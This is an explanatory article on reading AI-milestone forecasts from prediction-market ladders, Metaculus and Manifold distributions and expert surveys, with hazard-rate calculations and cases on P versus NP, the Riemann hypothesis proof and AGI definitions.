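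p × (1 − e^(−λu)) / (1 − e^(−λT))

where λ is the hazard expressed as a continuous rate. It agrees with the simpler formula if λ comes from the contract's own price. Nechepurenko instead estimates λ from similar contracts that paid Yes, and this makes a large difference.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, estimated a rate of 0.241 per day from 18 military and geopolitical contracts, so half of such events would happen within 2.9 days of the contract's opening. With that rate, the baseline for a 30-cent contract with a year left would stay at 30 cents for more than eleven months and then collapse in the final days. This happens because the sample leaves out every contract whose event never happened, which makes events look much faster than they are. At 0.241 per day, more than 99% of contracts with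 a month left would settle as Yes, whereas Fan and colleagues found that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no contracts settled as No. For an AI contract, it is better to use the hazard implied by its own price.

Constant hazard is only an assumption. It fitted Nechepurenko's 18 military and geopolitical contracts acceptably, and also five on corporate disclosures, though five are too few to prove much. It failed for 16 contracts on regulatory decisions, which included both scheduled announcements that came within two days and formal deliberations that took between one and six months.

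*Information Leakage at Population Scale* found the same problem in a larger sample. Across 57 contracts from late 2024 onwards, a constant hazard fitted badly, and a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rise or fall over time, fitted much better. But among the 22 contracts on formal regulatory decisions, the constant hazard fitted better. Mixing fast events with slow ones can make the hazard appear to fall, because the fast ones happen early and the slow ones remain.

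Uncertainty about an AI milestone can work like such a mixture. Traders may not know whether current methods can solve a problem, and each month without a solution makes that a little less likely. The price should then fall faster than the table shows. If traders expect AI systems to keep improving, the hazard rises with time and the price should fall more slowly. With six months left, the 30-cent contract would be worth 21 cents if the hazard doubled in the second half of the year and 11 cents if it halved, so a fall to anywhere in that range is weak evidence that traders have changed their minds.

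*Information Leakage at Population Scale* also measured how much of the fall in real prices comes from the passing of time. Among 88 contracts that eventually paid Yes, prices had typically dropped between the contract's opening and the event. In the formal regulatory group, the median drop was 21% of the distance from the opening price to a dollar, and subtracting the expected decay reduced it to 2%. For military and corporate events from the same period, the correction reduced the drop from 55% to 34%. It explained none of the 80% drop before scheduled announcements. Each group contains 14 to 22 contracts, so the percentages are rough. The final formula printed in that paper is unsuitable for repeating the correction because it gives a price of zero on the day the contract opens and then rises. The version in *ForesightFlow* runs in the right direction.

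### The contracts on P versus NP

Kalshi has a ladder on when somebody will resolve P versus NP, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Ken (2019), in *predicting when pnp is resolved*, discusses a study of how long mathematical conjectures stay open, which found that the best model was a constant 1% chance of a solution per year. At that rate, a contract on an answer before 2028 would have been worth about one cent in November 2026, but traders paid about five cents.

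On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, found with the AI model Claude. The proof came about nine years before the date Metaculus had been showing. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified it the next day, and that attention turned to P versus NP. Traders had another reason to reconsider, because in October models from OpenAI and then Anthropic had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger form of the common belief that P does not equal NP.

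Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the "before 2028" contract rose from about 5% to above 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the jump an overreaction but adds that the contract should have cost more than five cents before the announcement. On 25 November, with 37 days left, the "before 2027" contract was at 16%, which Mowshowitz considers too high. Mowshowitz writes that the odds for the 2029, 2030 and 2035 contracts "make no sense and are too low".

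A rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. The Riemann proof would justify that rise only if it were 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved before 2028 as in a world where it is not. That would be very strong evidence for a proof in a different field to provide, although the proof also showed that AI could solve a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. If the right price beforehand had been 15 cents, the required factor would be less than 6.

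The near-term prices fit together oddly when converted to hazards. A 16% chance in 37 days is a hazard of 0.47% a day. If the chance of an answer before 2028 was 50%, the hazard in 2027 was only 0.14% a day. The prices therefore implied that an answer was about three times as likely on a day in December as on an average day in 2027. With a constant hazard up to the end of 2027, "before 2027" would have cost about 6 cents.

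A rumour could justify the higher price of 16 cents, which is otherwise hard to defend. If traders suspected that a laboratory already had a proof and was checking it, the next few weeks would be the most likely time for an announcement. Patrick McKenzie, whose post drew Mowshowitz's attention to the contracts, said he was staying out because he had no better "whisper network" than the typical buyer.

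The same arithmetic can test the prices of later deadlines. With "before 2028" at 50 cents, the hazard for 2027 is about 40%. For the hazard to stay at 40% during 2028, "before 2029" would have to cost 70 cents. A price of 55 cents would mean that the hazard drops to 10% while AI systems are improving quickly.

Someone could coherently believe in such a drop. P versus NP may be either solvable soon with the methods that worked in 2026 or unsolvable by any method for decades, and two years without a solution would suggest the latter. The locked-capital discount may also lower the later prices slightly, despite the interest that Kalshi pays. A simpler explanation is that news drew buyers to the contract people were talking about, while few traded the others. A ladder is least reliable in the days after a shock, when only some of its prices have moved. Taken literally, this ladder implied a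 median date around the end of 2027, but that estimate depends entirely on one contract whose price had risen tenfold in a week.

### How much prices reveal about the date

The price of a deadline contract depends on both whether the event will happen and when. Fan and colleagues separated the two for 338 ladders of 1,551 Polymarket contracts in total, on geopolitical events such as strikes, ceasefires and talks. They repaired and interpolated each ladder as described above and treated its prices on each day as one forecast of the event's date. Of the 338 ladders, 282 had enough recent trades for a forecast on at least one day, which gave 12,573 daily forecasts.

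Let F(d) be the probability that the event happens by deadline *d*, and π the probability that it happens by the last deadline. Then

F(d) = π × G(d)

where G(d) is the probability that the event happens by *d* if it happens by the last deadline. A week before the US strike on Iran, for example, the prices of 20 cents for 28 February and 75 cents for 31 December meant that a strike, if it came within the year, had a 27% chance of coming by 28 February.

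Fan and colleagues scored each forecast by the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits exactly into a part for "whether" and a part for "when". For example, if a robot passes the kitchen test in 2028, the invented ladder had given that year 17%, which is 45% for a pass by 2030 times 38% for a pass in 2028 if one comes by 2030. The score is

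log₂ 0.17 = log₂ 0.45 + log₂ 0.378 = −1.152 − 1.404 = −2.556

Fan and colleagues measured the information in each part by comparing it with a baseline. For "whether", the baseline was the share of events that happened on ladders with a similarly distant last deadline. For "when", they kept the market's π but spread it over the period at a constant daily hazard, as someone who knew nothing about the date would. In the kitchen example, the constant hazard gives 2028 only 27% of the 45%, for a timing score of −1.912. The ladder's timing score is better by 0.51 bits, where each bit means a doubling of the probability given to the actual outcome.

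On average, the real prices gave 0.25 bits more information than the comparison about whether an event would happen and 0.04 bits more about when. This means they typically gave the right answer about 19% more probability on "whether" and about 3% more on "when". Timing made up 13% of the total gain. The timing gain is uncertain, because many of the ladders concerned the same few conflicts and the margin of error includes zero.

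Prices helped predict when an event would happen only once traders already thought it likely. Days when π was at least 50% supplied 96% of the timing information. When π was below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than a constant hazard would have.

The dates implied by prices were correspondingly poor. For 50 events, Fan and colleagues took the ladder's prices one day before the first public report and used the earliest deadline whose contract cost at least 50 cents as the implied date. No contract cost that much for eight of the events. For the other 42, the implied date fell a median of 18 days after the event, and it was within three days for only 11 of them. This method exaggerates the delay somewhat, because it always picks a listed deadline instead of interpolating, and the next deadline may be weeks away. But wide gaps between deadlines cannot explain most of the delay.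 In a larger group of 72 events, the nearest deadline was typically less than two days after the event, and its contract cost only 43 cents.

Prices can also point to a date that is too early. In mid-January, a contract on a US strike on Iran by 31 January reached 78 cents and then paid nothing. The contract for 28 February cost about 60 cents at the end of January but had fallen to 7 cents by 27 February, the day before the strike.

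Traders bet heavily on dates despite knowing so little about them. Gains and losses from timing totaled $836 million, compared with $662 million from whether the events would happen. Fan and colleagues estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the accounts active on at least five ladders had skill at timing. Following those accounts' recent purchases would not have improved on a forecast from current prices alone.

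### Warnings and accuracy figures

To estimate whether an event is imminent, a reader can start with the contract that has the nearest suitable deadline, but must adjust its price because it also covers the days after the period of interest. If a contract with 30 days left costs 60 cents, assuming a constant hazard gives a chance of 1 − 0.4^(7/30), or 19%, for the next seven days.

Fan and colleagues tested how much this correction helps by counting every probability of at least 50% as a warning that the event would happen within seven days:

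| | Price of one contract | Probability from the whole ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by the event | 24.1% | 44.5% |
| Events preceded by a warning | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.033 |

Warnings from the whole ladder were right nearly twice as often as those from the single contract, but there were far fewer. For a fairer comparison, Fan and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each method until it caught half of the events. Warnings from the whole ladder were then right 26.5% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the single contract. A machine-learning model trained on other ladders did no better than simple interpolation.

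The study also shows why an accuracy figure can mislead. Polymarket has reported that its prices are 90.4% accurate one month before contracts settle, counting a price as correct if it is on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of its yes-or-no contracts settle as No, so a site that priced every contract at one cent would be right 74% of the time without predicting a single Yes. Fan and colleagues recommend also publishing recall, the share of contracts paying Yes that had cost at least 50 cents beforehand. A week before the strike on Iran, 25 contracts on it were still trading. All seven that settled as No cost less than 50 cents, but only eight of the 18 that paid Yes cost at least 50 cents, so recall was 44%.

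AGI contracts whose deadlines passed without AGI all settled as No, so low prices on them counted as accurate. This record gives little reason to expect that prices will rise before AGI does arrive.

### From geopolitical events to AI milestones

The arithmetic for a ladder of contracts with different deadlines is the same for any event. The measurements apply less well to other events, because they come from markets about conflicts on one platform, mostly over periods of days to months.

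Within that sample, prices differed greatly by type of event. One day before the first report, the typical contract on talks, meetings or calls cost 97 cents, while the typical contract on a military strike or a ceasefire cost only 32 cents. Fan and colleagues compared these events with 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates are known in advance. The day before, all the contracts on what the banks would decide were on the right side of 50 cents, compared with 56% for the geopolitical events. More trading did not seem to bring earlier warnings.

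AI milestones probably vary just as much. A model launch with a published date resembles a central-bank decision. The Riemann proof was more like a strike, since a few people knew about it early. According to the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, he and Claude reached the result on 16 November, four days before the public heard of it. Anyone can watch a score on a public benchmark climb, so prices might be more informative about when it will pass a threshold than they were about ceasefires. Nobody has yet run the same test on AI ladders.

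For now, the year-by-year detail in low-priced AI contracts deserves little trust. Suppose that contracts on some milestone cost 2, 6 and 15 cents for the ends of 2027, 2028 and 2029. These prices suggest a hazard that rises quickly. But at prices this low, traders in geopolitical markets predicted timing less accurately than a constant hazard did. Here, a constant hazard that reaches 15% by the end of 2029 would give about 5% for 2027 and 10% for 2028. The reader can report the 15% but should treat the difference between 2% and 5% for 2027 as unresolved.

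## Reading date forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and expert panels

Forecasters on Metaculus enter a full probability distribution over dates, so nobody has to assemble one from separate contracts. But most readers see only the median, and have to work out the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 from other figures.

### What forecasters enter on Metaculus

On Metaculus, a forecaster places a bell-shaped curve over a range of dates and adjusts its position and width with sliders. Each forecast can combine up to five curves with different weights. For example, a forecaster could put 70% of the probability in a narrow curve around 2029, for the case where current methods are good enough, and 30% in a wide curve around 2045, for the case where they are not.

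The site's density view shows which dates are more likely than others, but the height of the curve is not a probability. In one of the site's own examples, the height at a single point is 2.97, which is above the maximum probability of 1. The cumulative view shows the probability that the event happens by each date, so it is the one to use for "the chance by 2030".

A headline such as "2033 (2029 – 2044)" gives the median, then the lower and upper quartiles in brackets. The forecast gives a 25% chance of a date before 2029 and a 25% chance of a date after 2044, so half the probability lies outside the bracketed range. Readers used to margins of error may mistake the range for the earliest and latest plausible dates.

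Each question also has a first and a last date. Forecasters can put probability beyond a bound only if it is open rather than closed, and the site reports the total beyond each open bound. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about a Millennium Prize problem and has a range from 2030 to 2070, with both ends open. In August 2025 its 18 forecasters gave 26.8% to dates before 2030 and 6.7% to dates after the range. The site showed the lower quartile only as "<01 Jan 2030", because more than a quarter of the probability fell before the range began. It did not show how that probability was divided among the years before 2030.

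An event that never happens counts as later than the last date, so the 6.7% covers both 2075 and never. A median from a question with an open upper bound therefore allows for the chance that the event never happens. With a closed upper bound, forecasters can't assign any probability to "never", so the median is conditional on the event happening within the range.

### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

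Metaculus takes each participant's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast *n* a weight proportional to e^√n, so recent forecasts count more. For a yes-or-no question, the community forecast is the weighted median. For a date question, it is the weighted average of participants' probability curves, so the quartiles are further apart when forecasters are unsure or disagree.

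With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so carry half of the weight, so a few dozen people can move a forecast that appears to represent all 1,900. The newest nine or ten carry half of the weight when there are 65 forecasters.

Metaculus weights forecasts by their order, not their age, so the community forecast stays the same if nobody visits a question for a year. Forecasters who haven't changed their minds can "reaffirm" an old forecast, and by default the site withdraws any forecast that its author hasn't updated or reaffirmed for 10% of the question's lifetime. This rule has little effect on questions about distant milestones. The main question on artificial general intelligence opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so the site would wait almost 18 years before withdrawing a forecast.

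### Two forecasts with the same median

Carla and Dan, two more hypothetical forecasters, both give the end of 2033 as their median for the kitchen test, seven years from the start of 2027. Carla's quartiles are 5 and 9.8 years from that start, and Dan's are 2.8 and 17.5.

A lognormal distribution is a convenient curve for waiting times like these. It assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, which rules out dates in the past and allows a long tail of late ones. If *l*, *m* and *u* are the waits until the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, the spread is

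σ = ln(u/l) / 1.349

and the probability that the event happens within *t* years is

Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The 1.349 is the distance between the quartiles of that bell curve. Carla's σ is 0.50 and Dan's is 1.36. For the end of 2030, *t* is 4, so Carla's probability is Φ(−1.12), or 13%, and Dan's is Φ(−0.41), or 34%.

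| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | End of 2031, October 2036 | October 2029, mid-2044 |
| Probability by the end of 2027 | Less than 0.1% | 8% |
| Probability by the end of 2030 | 13% | 34% |
| Median date | End of 2033 | End of 2033 |
| Probability by the end of 2040 | 92% | 70% |
| Most likely year | 2032 | 2028 |
| Mean date | December 2034 | August 2044 |

If a contract on a pass by the end of 2030 cost 25 cents, Dan would want to buy Yes and Carla No, even though a newspaper could report that they agree on the date.

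A reader who has the quartiles as well as the median can estimate the probability for most nearby dates. Between the quartiles, the choice of curve has little effect because any curve must pass through the same three known points. Far outside them, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed curve, so the "less than 0.1%" for Carla reflects the lognormal curve as much as her opinion.

### Median, mean and most likely year

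Dan's forecast has a most likely year of 2028, a median date at the end of 2033 and a mean date in 2044. The mean is the latest of the three because it averages all the possible dates, weighted by probability, so even a small chance of a very late date can make it much later. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from 2040 to 2090 would leave Dan's median unchanged but make his mean two and a half years later. If the event might never happen, there is no mean date unless someone sets a latest date to use in the calculation.

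Metaculus headlines use the median, but Manifold's "when" questions often display a mean. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* offered ranges of years as competing answers. In July 2025 the prices were as follows:

| Range | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 31% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 33% |
| 2035 to 2039 | 18% |
| 2040 to 2044 | 10% |
| 2045 to 2050 | 9% |

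The site displayed a single date, 2 March 2034, above the ranges. Multiplying the middle of each range by its probability, adding the results and dividing by the total probability of 101% (the excess comes from rounding) gives a mean in late March 2034, so the site evidently used a similar method. The median is more than a year earlier, near the end of 2032. The answers stopped at 2050, so traders could not bet on a later date or on never.

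The range with the highest percentage may not contain the most likely year. By July 2025 only about four and a half years of the first range remained, so its 31% averaged 6.9% a year, compared with 6.6% a year for 2030 to 2034. Unequal ranges can mislead far more, because a ten-year range will usually get a higher percentage than a two-year one.

Other Manifold questions list several deadlines on one page. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* had prices of 29% for 2027, 42% for 2028, 50% for 2029 and 53% for 2030. The 50% price for "before 2029" puts the median on the last day of 2028. The price fell from 68% for 2032 to 66% for 2033, but the probability can't fall as the deadline moves later, so the two prices are averaged to give 67% for both years.

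Manifold also has numeric questions. Traders bet on where the year will fall within a fixed range, and the site displays an "expected" value, which is again a mean.

### When the median assumes that the milestone will come

Expert panels sometimes forecast separately whether a milestone will be reached and when. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked both groups for the probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a demanding definition based on professional work. It then asked for the year in which they expected that agreement, assuming it happens.

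As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, the median expert put the chance before 2100 at 80% and, if it happens, the median year at 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. These are conditional medians. The 20% of cases in which AGI does not arrive this century play no part in them, so they have to come back in before anyone compares 2050 with a contract price:

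| Deadline | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%, so "Experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast by ten percentage points. The overall median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 62.5% = 50%. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 gives a date of about 2057. For superforecasters, the overall probability by 2047 is also 40%.

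The multiplication is only approximate for a panel, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians across the experts. The expert who gave the median answer to one question may have given an extreme answer to the other. Multiplying each expert's own answers and then taking the median could give a slightly different figure.

A conditional median is more misleading when the event is less likely to ever happen. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 45% chance of happening this century, with a median date of 2040 if it does. Their overall probability that it happens by 2040 is then 22.5%, and they have no overall median date before 2100.

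A survey also goes out of date between waves. The same panelists forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with an actual level of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

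### The forecast for the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, gives a rare chance to check a long-range date forecast against the outcome. In July 2025 Metaculus listed its forecast for the proof beside a related question, *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). The median of 65 forecasters was April 2044, and the quartiles were 19 June 2030 and February 2075.

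Metaculus also had a second question on the Riemann hypothesis, in a group covering all the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2025, its 21 forecasters put the Riemann hypothesis at December 2059. The difference of more than 15 years between the two questions is probably due more to who answered each one than to mathematics.

According to Mowshowitz, the main forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026. It moved earlier in the autumn as AI systems solved hundreds of other problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate was 2035 only days before the announcement on 20 November, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

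Stale forecasts explain part of the error. Mowshowitz points out that many participants do not update their forecasts, so the forecasters' real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. The weighting formula makes this plausible because forecasters who stayed away kept some influence. With about 65 forecasters, several would have had to return after the October results before the median moved far.

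The medians also made the forecast look more confident than it was. The July 2025 quartiles implied a 25% chance of a proof by June 2030, which would have made a more informative headline than "2044". For a proof by 20 November 2026, about 16 months after the forecast, they imply a probability of roughly 8% assuming a constant hazard up to the lower quartile, or 6% using a lognormal curve through the quartiles. The forecasters therefore treated a proof this early as unlikely, at odds of roughly 12 or 15 to 1 against, but far from impossible.

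Manifold's traders were more optimistic. In February 2026, they priced "no proof" at 75% in *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, which left 25% for a proof, including 20 percentage points for a collaboration between humans and AI. But only 16 people had traded, and the rules required publication in a prestigious journal, which can take years. In April, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%, but that question covered only one developer, and the proof came from another.

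AI forecasters did no better. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the hazard rate is constant, even a median date of mid-2035 implies about 0.9% for 40 days, which is 18 times Claude's estimate. Claude later recognised that its largest mistake was to ignore the evidence in the question itself, since people seldom ask about such a specific window unless something may already have happened.

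### How much one early arrival proves

A forecaster who gives an 8% chance to each of 12 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so a single such event happening cannot show that the forecaster was badly calibrated. It can, however, change how much a reader trusts one forecaster relative to another. If one forecaster had given the event 8% and another 24%, the outcome would favour the second by 3 to 1, and a reader who had trusted them equally should now put 75% of that trust in the second.

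The early proof also gives no evidence about the rest of the curve. Two forecasters who both gave 8% to a proof by November 2026 get the same credit, even if one had a median of 2035 and the other 2060.

On a young forecasting site, the only questions about distant dates that can have resolved are those whose milestones arrived early. Metaculus has existed for about a decade, so a question with a median date of 2044 can have resolved only if the milestone arrived ahead of that date. Questions about milestones that will arrive later than forecast are still open. Anyone who checks only the resolved questions will conclude that forecasters always predict dates that are too late, even if their forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

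Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. Like the Riemann proof, this was a surprise. In November 2025 Metaculus's median date for the next solution to a Millennium Prize problem was September 2031, with a lower quartile of 1 October 2028. Assuming a constant hazard up to the lower quartile, that forecast implied about an 8% chance of a solution by September 2026, much the same as for Riemann.

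The two events count as little more than one surprise, because both came from the same jump in what AI can do in mathematics, and that jump made each far more likely. If they had been independent, the chance of both would have been 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.6%, and the case against the forecasters would be strong. The better criticism is that the forecasters gave too little probability to such a jump, and the same mistake could affect every forecast that depends on it.

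People disagree about how much this should change forecasts for other milestones. Häggström discusses the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than anyone expected, which would leave those forecasts mostly unchanged. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares granted the point but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. Soares's reply is strongest for milestones where a computer can check the answer, since AI systems can practise on those. It is weaker for the kitchen test, where each attempt takes an evening and a real kitchen.

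### Medians for AGI

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. The better known, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), sets a demanding standard that includes a robotics task. Anthony (2020) set a lower one for "weakly general" AI. The forecast for the demanding standard moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
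|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 10 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 18 April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | 13 October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| July 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

In between, the median was May 2033 on 24 December 2025, according to a Manifold question where people bet on the Metaculus figure. It was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored on 15 March 2026.

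These swings may not mean that individual people changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that an aggregate can move entirely because different people are forecasting, so it follows named individuals instead. The warning applies strongly to a question where the newest 60 forecasts carry half the weight.

In July 2026 Metaculus had about 1,900 forecasters on this question. A lognormal curve fits their three published dates well and gives probabilities of about 21% by the end of 2027, 43% by the end of 2029, 51% by the end of 2030 and 72% by the end of 2035.

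The July forecast needs some adjustment when read in December. If no system has met the standard since July, the passing of four months alone moves the median from November 2030 to about February 2031. The news from mathematics, which came after the July forecast, is a reason to move the median earlier, probably by more than those three months.

For weakly general AI, the July median on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. Another Metaculus question covers the number of months from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI. Its median was 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117. Adding the two medians does not give a reliable date for superintelligence, because the result, January 2030, is ten months before the site's own median for the first general AI system.

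When distributions have long tails, the medians for a project's stages do not add up to the median for the whole project. If a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years, the median for each stage is two years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median for the whole project is ten years, not four. The total is at least ten years whenever either stage takes nine, and the chance of that is five in nine.

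Manifold has a copy of the demanding Metaculus question with the same criteria. In December 2025, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed "2,036.04 expected", or January 2036, while Metaculus showed May 2033. The Manifold figure is a mean within a range that ends in 2100, and the Metaculus figure is a median, so the later Manifold date does not show that its traders expected AGI later. A lognormal curve through the Metaculus quartiles of late October, with every date after 2100 counted as 2100, has a mean of about 2042. Comparing means, Manifold's traders expected AGI roughly six years earlier than Metaculus's forecasters. The exact gap depends on the assumed tail, and only 23 people had traded on the Manifold question.

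Manifold's yearly questions, such as *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, use a looser definition without the robotics task. In February 2025 they stood at 47% for AGI before 2028 and 57% for AGI before 2029, which puts the median in spring 2028, two years before the Metaculus median at the time. Part of that gap came from the different definitions, so the gap does not measure how far the two groups disagreed about the pace of AI.

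## What has to happen for a contract to pay

The definition of a milestone affects contract prices as well as date forecasts, because an exchange pays according to a contract's written rules, or resolution criteria, whatever the title suggests. If the rules require video, the contract would pay nothing for a robot that passed the kitchen test in a house where nobody was filming. The contract could also pay when no robot had passed the test, if a doctored video fooled whoever applies the rules.

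### Working back from the price to the milestone

The chance that a contract pays is the sum of two parts:

P(Yes) = P(milestone) × P(Yes if milestone) + P(no milestone) × P(Yes if no milestone)

Suppose that a contract costs 14 cents and pays if any company announces AGI by a deadline, and that fees and delay are small enough to ignore. Ann thinks that if AGI exists by the deadline, there is a 60% chance that a company has announced it by then, since a developer might want months of checks first. If AGI does not exist, she sees an 8% chance that some company announces it anyway, perhaps to impress investors. With *m* as the probability that AGI exists by the deadline,

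0.14 = 0.60 × m + 0.08 × (1 − m)

m = (0.14 − 0.08)/(0.60 − 0.08) = 11.5%

Only about half of the 14 cents comes from announcements of real AGI (0.60 × 11.5% = 6.9%). If the contract paid, Ann should put the probability that AGI existed at only about 50%.

The answer depends heavily on her two estimates, and nobody has data for either. The same price of 14 cents gives these probabilities of AGI:

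| Chance of an announcement without AGI | 30% chance if AGI exists | 60% chance if AGI exists | 90% chance if AGI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43% | 21% | 14% |
| 5% | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| 8% | 27% | 12% | 7% |
| 12% | 11% | 4% | 3% |

The price can therefore overstate or understate the probability of the milestone. In the 60% column, the two errors cancel when the chance of a false announcement is about 6.5%. If Ann put that chance above 14%, the formula would give a negative probability. She should then buy the contract, because she would value it at more than 14 cents even if AGI were impossible.

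A contract with a December deadline pays nothing if a laboratory finishes an AGI on 20 December but announces it in January.

### What counts as AGI

The best-known questions about AGI have very different rules:

| Question | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, AGI announcement | A company officially announces that it has achieved AGI |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a text-only Turing test, scores 90% at resolving ambiguous pronouns, beats three quarters of students on the SAT mathematics section and learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* |
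| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assembles a model car from instructions, averages 90% on exam questions in many subjects (with at least 75% in each) and solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Manifold, adversarial Turing test | A system exists that could pass for human with judges who try hard to unmask it |
| Manifold, AGI before a given year | Someone creates and publicly announces a system that can learn and do any intellectual task a human can |

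Whether Kalshi's contract pays depends on what a company says about its own system. A website that tracks the exchanges based its figure for "Will AGI be achieved by 2026?" on that contract alone, though nobody had traded it that day. A reader could easily mistake this old price on a company's announcement for a broad forecast of AGI.

Each Metaculus question requires a single system to pass all four tests, so the date depends on the hardest one. An AI that could do every office job would still fail the demanding version if it could not assemble the model car. Somebody also has to run the tests. Developers tend to drop old benchmarks when newer ones appear, so a system could be able to pass for months before anyone demonstrates it.

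The Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart, is hard to define precisely. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to act human, for the human in 73% of chats. That result would be enough to resolve a question about brief chats, but Manifold's version also requires the human participants to try their best to prove that they are human. According to the text quoted on Manifold, its criteria were still a draft and could change. Traders there disagreed about whether even a strict test would measure AGI. One thought that many humans would fail it, and another thought that a machine would pass it a year or two late because the big laboratories train their models not to deceive people.

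The definition of a milestone can change its forecast date by years. In July 2026, Metaculus's medians for weakly general AI and for a more demanding version of general AI were more than three years apart. Manifold's yearly questions in spring 2025 showed a similar gap between AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. Traders gave AGI a 34% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 52% chance before 2029, which puts the median in November 2028. They gave ASI a 47% chance before 2033 and a 54% chance before 2034, which puts the median in mid-2033. Different people may have answered the two questions in each pair, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

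Someone who buys Yes on one question and No on a similar one can lose both bets if the questions have different rules. One trader called the price difference between two Manifold questions on AGI an "arbitrage opportunity", meaning a profit without risk, but that is true only if both questions resolve the same way.

### When one forecaster gives two milestones

A single report can also include forecasts for different milestones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

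Erdil's two estimates, 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by 2040, belong on separate curves, each with only one known point, because they describe different events. Full automation presumably needs robots, factories and willing customers as well as highly capable software, so it could come long after an intelligence explosion. Putting both estimates on one curve would imply a hazard of about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and only 4% a year afterwards. That would mean progress slows sharply, which Erdil did not forecast.

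### Three dates for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann proof was released publicly on 20 November 2026, but contracts on such a proof can depend on at least three other events: a successful computer check, acceptance by mathematicians, and a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The probability of the milestone itself is now 100%, so the price of any contract still open on the proof reflects only the chance that the proof will meet that contract's rules by its deadline.

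Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and the computer check took hours. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC that day. Lean's core checking program had accepted every file by about 18:17, and an independently written checker accepted the full proof at 19:05.

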